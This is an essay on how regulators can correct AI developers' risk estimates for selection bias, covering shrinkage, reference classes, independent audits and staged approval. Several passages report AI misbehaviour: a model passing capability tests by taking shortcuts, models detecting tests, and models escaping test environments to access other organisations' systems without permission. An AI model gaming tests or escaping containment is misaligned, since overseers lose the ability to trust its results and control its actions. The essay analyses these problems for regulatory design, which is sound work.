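Shrinkage also leads to many false refusals. In the model, 16% of applicants have a true risk within the limit. A regulator that takes estimates at face value approves 24% of applicants, and one that shrinks them approves 8%. *Bayesian-adjusted Estimates in Project Selection* (Tran, 2017) finds the same pattern for investments. When fewer than half of the proposals are truly good, a company that shrinks its estimates funds too few projects and one that doesn't funds too many. The projects chosen after shrinkage do better on average, but the company misses more of the big successes.

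Even this correction is too weak for a regulator concerned with total harm from many AI systems. A corrected log risk of −4 is a median, so half of the systems that submit −5 have a true risk above one in ten thousand. Some are far above it, which raises the ordinary average of the group's risks to 3.8 in ten thousand. De Reyck and colleagues argue that transport planners should base contingencies on the average overrun instead of the median, because only the average lets the government estimate the total cost of a large group of projects. The regulator should likewise use the average risk. To bring that down to one in ten thousand, it would have to require an estimate of about −6.15 or lower, which only about 1% of applicants would meet.

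### Why one uplift for every system fails

Adding the same amount to every estimate would be simpler, but it would overcorrect some estimates and undercorrect others. In the threshold model with a threshold of −4, approved systems' true log risks are on average 0.92 higher than their estimates, but the right correction is 0.5 for an estimate of −4 and 1.5 for an estimate of −6. Adding 0.92 to both would put the first system's risk too high by a factor of 2.6 and the second's too low by a factor of almost four.

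The correction is therefore too small for the systems that look safest. If the regulator rewarded very low estimates, for example with lighter monitoring or permission to sell the system more widely, it would give those privileges to the systems whose estimates still had the largest errors.

Eliasson and Fosgerau, who showed that selection alone can cause cost overruns, raise a different objection, that equal uplifts leave a ranking unchanged. If a planner raises the cost of every proposed road by 30%, the same proposals still have the best ratio of benefits to costs. But an uplift does change decisions under a fixed limit. A system with an estimate of −4.5 meets a limit of −4, but an uplift of 0.92 raises the estimate to −3.58, so the regulator refuses the system.

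Uplifts that differ between classes can change a ranking too, for better or worse. The International Transport Forum (2015) describes them as a way to compare projects more fairly. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries warned that large contingency allowances could distort comparisons (TransportXtra, *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*, 2017). The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review*, by an expert panel, calls such corrections "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects".

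Shrinkage adjusts an estimate more when the test behind it is less precise. Suppose one AI system has an estimate of −4.6 from a test with an error of 0.5, and another has an estimate of −5 from a test with an error of 1.5. The second looks safer, but shrinkage moves the first to −4.28 and the second to −3.62, so only the first meets the limit.

### Learning only from approved systems

A regulator usually learns only the outcomes of the systems it approved, since nobody uses the ones it refused. Antler and Bachi (2024), in *Naive Calibration*, study what happens when a decision-maker computes a uniform uplift from these outcomes and keeps updating it. They have reference-class forecasting in mind.

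In the threshold model, the regulator starts by approving systems that report −4 or lower. It later finds that their true log risks were on average 0.92 higher than reported, so it adds 0.92 to new estimates, and a system now has to report −4.92 or lower. The stricter threshold selects estimates that are too low by larger chance errors, and the next group's true log risks are 1.28 higher than reported. The regulator raises the uplift to 1.28, which lowers the threshold to −5.28, and the following round lowers it to −5.44. Each time, the regulator mistakes the effect of its own selection for a growing bias among developers.

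Antler and Bachi prove that under mild conditions the threshold eventually settles instead of tightening forever. One of their examples has the same numbers as the threshold model. Their equation implies that the threshold for reported estimates in this example settles at −5.56, although the paper's text gives a figure equivalent to −5.34. The right threshold is −5. At −5.56, the regulator approves 3.5% of applicants instead of 8%.

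Even this excessive caution is better than taking estimates at face value, because the systems that report between −5.56 and −4 have an average true log risk of about −3.8, which exceeds the limit. But the regulator wrongly rejects the systems that report between −5.56 and −5. Antler and Bachi conclude that reference-class forecasting may make cost forecasts too high and stop projects that would benefit society.

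Keeping records of refused and withdrawn applications breaks the cycle only if the regulator uses them properly. If developers are honest, their errors average zero across all applications. A uniform uplift based on complete records would then be zero too, and the regulator would return to a threshold of −4, where 55% of approvals are false.

The regulator should instead use the records to learn how true risk changes with the estimate. In the threshold model, it can get the shrinkage formula by fitting a straight line to the estimates and outcomes, even if it only has data on approved systems. Antler and Bachi show that this depends on the true relationship being linear. If some extremely low estimates came from faulty tests, for example, the relationship could flatten out, so that such estimates would indicate little extra safety. A line fitted to approved systems would then make the regulator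 too lenient.

Refused applications help to reveal such a bend because they provide data from the other side of the threshold. The regulator can get outcomes for some of them by retesting a sample more accurately, or by following systems that another country approved. It should include withdrawn applications too, since a developer may withdraw when it expects a refusal. Even without outcomes, the estimates in these files help the regulator calculate the average and spread of all submissions, which the shrinkage formula requires.

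### Which past cases resemble a new AI system?

No regulator has a reference class for AI like the one for British roads. A regulator could build one from earlier estimates for the same type of device, by the same developer, of the same hazard or based on the same kind of evidence.

The easiest reference class to use is devices of the same type, such as software that detects collapsed lungs. Many products do this job, and a regulator can compare the miss rate each manufacturer reported with the rate among later patients. But most of the FDA's public summaries omit a device's sensitivity, and software updates make it hard to match outcomes to the version the manufacturer tested.

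A developer's past estimates can help correct its new ones because they reflect its habits, including how hard it looks for faults and how much it leaves out. Across six of Epic's hospital prediction tools, accuracy in outside studies was on average about 0.08 lower than Epic's own figures. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for its updated sepsis tool, which that correction would have lowered to about 0.77. The four health systems that tested the tool measured between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had fixed the fault that caused much of the old error, so the correction would have made the new tool look worse than it was.

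Six tools is also well below the minimum of 20 that the British consultants recommend. A frontier developer may release only a few major models a year, and a new company has no record.

A regulator could pool every developer's estimates of the same hazard, such as how often users get past a model's safeguards to obtain help with hacking. Outcomes for that hazard would be available within months, but for catastrophes there may never be enough outcomes to measure the errors, however many estimates the reference class contains.

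Rapid progress also makes the average out of date. Suppose more capable models have raised the average log risk of applicants from −3 to −2, but the regulator still uses −3. It then corrects an estimate of −5 to −4 instead of −3.5, which understates the risk by a factor of about three.

A regulator could group estimates by how developers produced them, because weak elicitation can lower the results of hacking tests and biology tests alike. One class might contain all capability scores obtained with a standard set of tools and a week of work. The outcome for each score would be the best score that anyone later got from the same model on the same tasks. Such a class could grow quickly because it combines several developers and hazards.

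A reference class that compares models' original capability scores with later ones would measure errors only in those scores, not in estimates of harm. The errors may shrink as tools improve or grow as models detect tests more often. Later scores also depend on how hard people tried to raise them, so the original tests of models that attracted little attention would seem accurate.

A narrow class is more relevant but contains fewer cases, so the regulator's estimate of the average is less precise. In the threshold model, the typical error in that estimate would shift a corrected risk by a factor of about two with five past applicants, and 1.4 with 20. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in construction, where describing past projects in more detail makes the projects in a class more comparable but reduces their number.

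The regulator can combine reference classes. It can start with the average error for all developers and move toward a particular developer's own average as that developer builds up a record. This is shrinkage again, applied to the correction. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed a simulation in which combining a reference class with a model of the individual project gave smaller errors than either alone.

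The choice of reference class can change the corrected estimate considerably. If the average log risk of a class is −3, an estimate of −5 becomes −4. If a developer persuades the regulator that its system belongs with safer products, whose average is −4, the same estimate becomes −4.5, and the risk looks about three times lower. In its *Green Book supplementary guidance*, HM Treasury tells planners to adjust for the unique characteristics of each project, which is sensible but lets every promoter argue that its project is different. An AI regulator could limit such arguments by assigning each system to a class before seeing the developer's estimate.

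### Measuring test error without waiting for outcomes

A regulator can estimate the size of test errors before any system has been used, by having two teams test the same system independently. The true risk is the same for both, so any difference between their results comes from error. If each test's error has standard deviation *s*, the difference has variance 2s².

Suppose the regulator does this for many systems and finds that the differences have a variance of 2. Then s² = 1. In its files, which include refused and withdrawn applications, the estimates have an average of −3 and a variance of 2. That variance is t² + s², so t² = 1. The regulator now has every number in the shrinkage formula without having observed any accidents.

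The regulator would need a fair number of pairs to estimate *s* well. If the true value of *s* is 1, 20 pairs might give anything from about 0.7 to 1.3, and at 1.3 the regulator would demand a risk estimate below −9 instead of −5. With 100 pairs, the range is about 0.9 to 1.1.

Repeated tests also improve the estimate. If a developer submits the average of two independent tests, the variance of the error halves, and an average of −4.5 is enough for the regulator to judge the system at −4. A developer with a safe system would have a reason to pay for the second test.

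This approach misses every error the two teams share. If both use the same flawed questions or the same weak elicitation, their results may agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose half of the error variance is common to both tests. The regulator then calculates s² as 0.5 instead of 1, attributes the rest of the variation to real differences between systems, and accepts an estimate of −4.33. Systems with that estimate have a typical true risk of just over twice the limit.

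A bias that affects every test equally is even harder to find. If all the tests understate risk tenfold, comparing them won't reveal the error. The regulator needs real outcomes or a test that works differently to detect it. The two teams should therefore choose their own questions, tools and methods, even though this makes their results harder to compare.

### Safety margins in the European Union's code

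The European Union already asks developers for a cruder correction in its 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission calls the code a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. One part applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the drafters expected to number about 5 to 15.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to define measurable "risk tiers" for the main dangers, based on what a model can do. They may also use risk estimates. When they judge whether a danger is acceptable, they must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk".

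The margin has to allow for changes in the model after the assessment, such as improved capabilities, and for the possibility that people will get around its safeguards. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". The second example describes a reference class, though the code doesn't use the term. If a developer's earlier tests usually understated what its models could do, the code gives officials grounds to ask for a larger margin.

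But the code sets no size for the margin and no formula for calculating it. The developer decides what margin is appropriate and explains the choice in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The passage on margins does not require the developer to fix the size before seeing the test results. A developer could therefore find that its model is close to a tier and then decide that a small margin is enough.

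The shrinkage formula shows what a suitable margin would depend on. Rearranged, it gives the distance by which an estimate must fall below the limit:

margin = (m − limit) × s²/t²

With the average at −3, the limit at −4 and *t* = *s* = 1, the margin is 1, which is a factor of ten. If the test error rises to 1.5, the margin should be 2.25, or a factor of almost 180. If the test error stays at 1 but the limit is tightened to −5, the margin doubles to 2. A developer that uses the same margin for every hazard will therefore be least protected where its tests are noisiest and its limit is strictest.

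A single margin works better for a yes-or-no decision than a uniform uplift does for estimating risk, because the regulator only has to get the correction right at the threshold. However, the regulator can't use the margin to tell how dangerous the approved systems are. In the threshold model, a margin of 1 puts the threshold in the right place, but a system with a reported risk of −7 should be judged at −5, and adding the margin gives only −6.

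The code makes calculations of this kind optional, because it lets developers express risks in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be adjusted by a factor of ten. For capability tiers, a developer could still use test scores. If later testers have typically raised its models' scores by 20 percentage points, a model that scores 10 points below a tier should not count as safely below it. To make that comparison, the AI Office would need the original scores, the later scores and the margin the developer used each time. The code requires developers to report details of their margins, but a margin described only as "conservative" would not help the AI Office check the next one.

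## Independent audits and who controls them

In an audit, someone other than the developer looks for errors in a system's risk estimate by examining the developer's evidence or testing the system again. A reference class instead corrects the estimate based on how wrong the estimates for other systems were. How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor does and on who chooses and pays the auditor.

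### What each kind of audit can find

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, describes several kinds of outside assessment. An assessor can review the developer's reasoning or test design, repeat the developer's tests, or run new ones.

Suppose the X-ray system from the first example has a true miss rate of 6%, but its developer counted only 16 misses in 400 cases and reported 4%. A reviewer who reads the application may notice that all the scans came from one hospital or that the developer excluded unclear images, but won't discover that a software bug discarded some of the failures. An auditor who repeats the test on the same 400 scans would probably find the bug. But if the developer just happened to test on easier scans, the system will miss the same 16 cases again and the auditor will confirm the 4%. Only a test on new scans can reveal this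 kind of underestimate, because the system would miss about 24 of another 400 cases on average.

Frontier models can give different answers to the same prompt, so repeating a test reduces the effect of chance on the result. Repetition doesn't make up for weak elicitation, so an auditor has to try other methods to find an ability that the developer's prompts missed.

Reviews of the reasoning are still necessary when auditors run new tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes that such reviews catch, including treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, and assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks. If a biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, running it on new questions will only measure that knowledge more precisely.

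The Forum reports that assessors who repeat tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This saves money, but it could miss the worst errors. In the earlier example with a few badly faulty tests, a reported risk of one in a hundred million was a stronger sign of a fault than a reported risk near the limit. An auditor should therefore also check some of the most reassuring results, and a few picked at random.

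### How a fresh test measures selection bias

In the threshold model, a regulator approves systems with an estimated log risk of −4 or lower. The approved systems' estimates average −4.83, but their true log risks average −3.92. Suppose an auditor retests every approved system, with a new and independent error. Nobody used these results to choose the systems, so their errors average zero and the results average −3.92. The difference of 0.92 between the average original estimate and the average audit result is the selection bias.

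The auditor's test doesn't have to be more accurate than the developer's for this to work. Each result may be off by a factor of ten, but the errors mostly cancel across many systems. With 50 approved systems, the measured bias would typically be within about 0.2 of the right figure. If developers had also deliberately understated risk in their reports, the measured bias would include that, and the regulator would need to retest refused systems to separate the two effects.

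Reanalysing the developer's old data is a poor substitute. Bastani and colleagues show this with algorithms that assign refugees to the cities where a statistical model predicts they are most likely to find work. They simulated data in which no assignment could do better than chance, yet the usual evaluation method still showed employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of such algorithms had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

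The usual safeguard is to split the data in half, using one half to choose the assignments and the other to predict how well they will do. This removes the effect of random noise. But if the statistical model is too simple, or fills gaps in the data in a particular way, both halves will produce similar mistakes, and the predictions will repeat the errors that made the chosen assignments look good. Bastani and colleagues prefer to look at what happened to people who had, by chance, already gone where the algorithm would have sent them. After this criticism, one of the original research teams developed estimates that don't depend on such a model. The algorithms may therefore help refugees, even though the first evidence was unsound.

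An auditor that builds a second statistical model from a developer's records could repeat the developer's underestimate of risk. The auditor needs to observe what the system does in cases the developer did not supply.

### What happens when the fresh test decides

Once a regulator uses the new results to make decisions, it selects on their errors too. Suppose it withdraws approval from every system whose new result is above −4. Slightly more than half of the approved systems fail. Among the rest, the new results average −4.99 but the true log risks average −4.33, so the audit understates the typical risk by a factor of almost five. The regulator would need a third test to measure this remaining bias.

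If the regulator ignored the developer's result and judged every applicant by the auditor's equally accurate test alone, the bias would still be 0.92. An independent auditor has no motive to deceive, but its test can still underestimate risk by chance. The advantage of a second test comes from combining its result with the first. The table compares ways of doing this, all with a threshold of −4.

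| Rule for approval | Share approved | Typical factor by which true risk exceeds the estimate | Average true log risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test passes | 24% | 8 | −3.92 |
| Average of developer's test and audit passes | 21% | 3.7 | −4.13 |
| Same average, but half the error variance is shared | 22% | 5.7 | −4.01 |
| Developer's test and audit both pass | 11% | 4.6 | −4.33 |

Averaging two independent tests cuts the bias from 0.92 to 0.56, while the regulator approves almost as many systems as before. If the auditor uses many of the developer's questions and tools, the two tests share errors and averaging them reduces the bias less. Requiring systems to pass both tests makes the approved systems safest, but the regulator refuses about half of the applicants whose true risk is within the limit, compared with about a third under the developer's test alone.

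A bad audit can be worse than none. Suppose an auditor has too little time and understates risk tenfold on average. If the regulator averages the auditor's estimate with an honest developer's, it approves 34% of applicants instead of 24%, and the approved systems are slightly more dangerous than those it would have approved without the audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to get accurate audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater.

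As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

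Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was the 473 plants subject to these audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

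1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

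Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The real readings were not bunched just below the limit, so the plants had not cut pollution only enough to comply. Across all pollutants, the old audits reported readings as compliant 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks did. The new arrangement cut these false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about 80%. It also cut auditors' understatement of pollution levels by about 70%.

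Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them. This makes it unlikely that the new system just attracted more honest auditors. It also suggests that a higher income did not in itself make firms more honest, because a firm would have had that income at every plant it audited. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings in the narrow range below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

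The plants responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new arrangement than in plants under the old one. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

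The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Stricter audits therefore changed behaviour where companies risked a severe penalty. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of these plants.

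### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or rechecks. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even when an agency rechecks some readings. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can secretly pay an assigned auditor.

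The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus began only in the second year. Auditors had been reporting less pollution at the treated plants as the plants cleaned up. When the bonus started, reported pollution at those plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but it isn't experimental evidence, since something else could have changed at the same time.

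Tentative evidence suggests that rechecks also help on their own. In the last season, audit firms that had recently been rechecked at one plant under the old system became more accurate at their other plants under that system, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too.

Tests of AI models give less consistent results than pollution tests at textile plants, which affects how a regulator could copy the Gujarat reform. Auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a large disagreement was a sign of bad work. Two competent teams testing an AI model may get very different scores because one found a better way to elicit its abilities. A bonus for agreeing with the recheck would penalize that team if the recheck was weaker. It would be better to reduce an auditor's pay when a recheck finds a dangerous ability that the auditor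 missed, but not when the auditor found more than the recheck did.

### Honest auditors and ratings shopping

Gujarat's auditors were often dishonest, but developers can get misleading audits even from honest auditors. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp model agencies that rate the safety of bonds and other investments. Every agency's estimate in the model is unbiased, but the company selling the investment can see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable, so the ratings investors see are too optimistic.

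This shopping helps the seller only when the agencies disagree. They tend to rate a simple investment similarly, so the seller gains little by asking for more ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that sellers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s without much apparent harm, and that a bias emerged once investments became complex enough for honest ratings to differ.

AI systems vary in the same way. If three auditors test a system for reading X-rays and their errors in base-10 log risk have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest estimate understates the risk by a factor of about 1.5 on average. If they instead judge whether a frontier model could help cause a catastrophe, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the factor is about seven. With ten auditors it rises to about 35. This illustrates another of Skreta and Veldkamp's results, that more competition between agencies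 makes the bias worse.

Sellers can also pressure a ratings agency before it publishes anything. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, who said that banks paid only if they got the rating they wanted. A bank that disagreed with Moody's could adjust its numbers or try a competitor.

There is some evidence that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between German banks.

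Letting investors order the ratings would reduce the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could also cause the market for information to collapse. Each investor may prefer to let someone else pay. A central pool like the one in Gujarat avoids this problem if every developer has to contribute. A regulator could also require developers to register each audit before it begins and submit every result, much as drug companies register trials.

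### Proposed rules for frontier AI auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Audits would cover the whole company, including its products, how it uses models internally and how it protects them from theft. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming results on tests the developer picked.

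The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on the company's own statements. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A regulator that receives a lower-level audit should therefore assume that the audit may repeat some of the developer's errors, whether deliberate or not.

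To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial ties and make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", whose standards the government approves, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies under a 2002 law.

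These rules resemble safeguards Gujarat already had. Certification and the threat of losing it did little there while plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody rechecked the readings. The proposed oversight body would add most if it retested a random sample of audits itself. Brundage and colleagues recognise the payment problem and call for urgent exploration of alternatives that make auditors less dependent on their clients, but their summary doesn't choose one. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would presumably gain business if audits became standard.

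### What evaluators can see

An independent auditor still needs enough access to find what the developer missed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal calculations in full and train it further.

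Giving evaluators more access corrects particular errors. A model that refuses to help make a biological weapon may still be capable of helping, so evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse to measure that capability. Evaluators who can train the model further may find abilities that prompting alone does not reveal. Information about the developer's internal tests can show which areas the developer neglected. Access to the same version over a longer period lets other teams repeat the work, which makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best results.

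Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues contrast this with assessments lasting more than 20 working days, in which evaluators can design tests for the particular model and fix those that go wrong. The European Union's code of practice provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access could suffice for a minor update, while a large jump in capability calls for more.

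OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators explain what claim a test was meant to support, which tools the model had and how much computing power it could use. In one British test of hacking skills, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance by up to 59%, and the score was still rising at the largest amount tested. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound. An auditor that treated it as the model's limit would understate the risk.

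Audits can also lower an estimate. METR first calculated that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tests by taking shortcuts, and excluding those successes cut the figure to about 6 hours.

OpenAI says it gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, along with records of the models' intermediate reasoning where evaluators need them. It also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. This should reduce weak elicitation, but auditors who all follow the developer's advice may overlook the same things. They should treat the advice as a minimum and spend part of their time on methods the developer did not suggest. The playbook covers how to test a model, but not who should choose or pay the tester.

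The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, supporting outside assessments "where appropriate" as a complement to a developer's internal work. In the practice it describes, developers choose the timing and depth of assessments based on what they expect to be most useful. That may produce good technical advice, but it also lets a developer decide that its most doubtful result does not need an audit.

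### Security, cost and scarce expertise

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of a model's safeguards, or use an unrestricted model to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can study a model through a controlled connection without receiving a copy, or read sensitive documents in a secure room at the company. Other industries already use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Some newer technical methods for protecting secrets are still too cumbersome for routine use with large models.

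Testing a model's hacking skills creates a further danger because the model can escape the test environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. If large developers sometimes fail to contain their own tests, a small auditor may do worse. This is a good reason to run such tests in a facility with strong containment, but the auditor can still choose the tests.

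Full replication takes a lot of computing and staff time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that assessors may need details of a developer's methods that it can't safely share, and that evaluation lacks common technical standards. Cost is a stronger objection for inexpensive products with many applicants, such as medical software, than for a frontier model that earns billions of dollars. A regulator could recheck a random fifth of the cheaper products, as Gujarat did with its audits, as long as no developer knows in advance whether its product will be chosen.

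The shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to assign, but a regulator of frontier AI might have only a handful, and some of those may already advise the developer in question. Because the industry has so few clients, an auditor that loses one may lose much of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, so that no single organisation needs expertise in all of biology, hacking and corporate governance. Governments can also test models themselves, as American officials now do under executive order 14409, so that the developer does not control the tester's pay.

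### State laws and the White House accord

American states rely mainly on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), California's SB 53 depends on frontier developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence for them, and it empowers government bodies to check the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

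Under this approach, the body that verifies a developer's claims does not depend on the developer for its fees. But as enacted, SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, not to hire any. Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Without it, officials may be able to confirm that a company published what the law requires, but not that its figures are right.

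The White House accord promises audits. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

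The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also lists self-policing as one of the accord's basic terms. According to the text, governments may eventually turn the commitments into law.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the companies to hire their auditors and 31 January 2027 for them to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan notes that they have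 no deadline for finishing.

Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably chooses and pays it. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. These gaps are real, although Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

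Under the accord, auditors also assess whether a company's controls work, which they might do largely from documents and interviews. The accord does not clearly require a new test of how dangerous a model is. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could still decide themselves whether to require such a test and whether a company may replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

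## Staged approval, monitoring and payment tied to evidence

Reference classes and audits improve the risk estimate a regulator relies on. Even without a better estimate, a regulator can change the terms of approval so that an underestimate does less damage or a developer with a dangerous system gains less by applying.

### Limited release before full approval

Under staged approval, a developer first releases its system to a few users or in a few places and counts what goes wrong. The regulator then expands the permission, renews it on the same terms or withdraws it. Suppose ten hospitals try the X-ray system with a true miss rate of 6%, and together see 2,000 collapsed lungs. The system has only about a 3% chance of appearing to meet the 5% limit, compared with nearly one in four in the developer's original test. The new cases, like an audit's results, played no part in the first decision,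 and they also come from real use.

California already issues permits for driverless cars in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require 50,000 miles in each of two testing phases for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The department can later limit the company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather its cars drive in, so it doesn't have to choose between full permission and none.

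The freeway ban on Waymo is a partial withdrawal of this kind. KQED reports that it lasts until the company shows it has taken effective corrective action. But withdrawing permission also prevents a company from gathering the best evidence for restoring it. The order covers testing on freeways as well as carrying passengers, so Waymo may have to prove its fix on closed tracks or in simulations.

California's rules let officials revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk" but do not define the term, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This discretion lets officials act on hazards nobody foresaw, but it also makes it easy to tolerate a disappointing record once many people depend on a service. A regulator can guard against this by announcing, before the data arrive, what record would justify expansion. It can also let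 permission expire on a fixed date unless the developer delivers the data. Developers might otherwise be late, as drug companies often are with promised follow-up studies.

### What a harmless record proves

Suppose that *n* independent uses of a system cause no harm. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore about

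3/n

To confirm that a system causes harm in at most one in 10,000 uses, a regulator needs to observe about 30,000 uses without harm. If one use causes harm, the regulator needs about 47,000 uses in total. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators apply the same "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in trials.

By this measure, California's mileage requirement is low. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that a car's crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 that TechSpot reports. A car that crashes four times as often as a human driver would have a 44% chance of completing those miles without a crash. The requirement can keep out very bad cars, but the state has to rely on the safety case and later monitoring to catch other unsafe ones.

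Deaths are so rare that no test programme could realistically drive far enough to measure the death rate of driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

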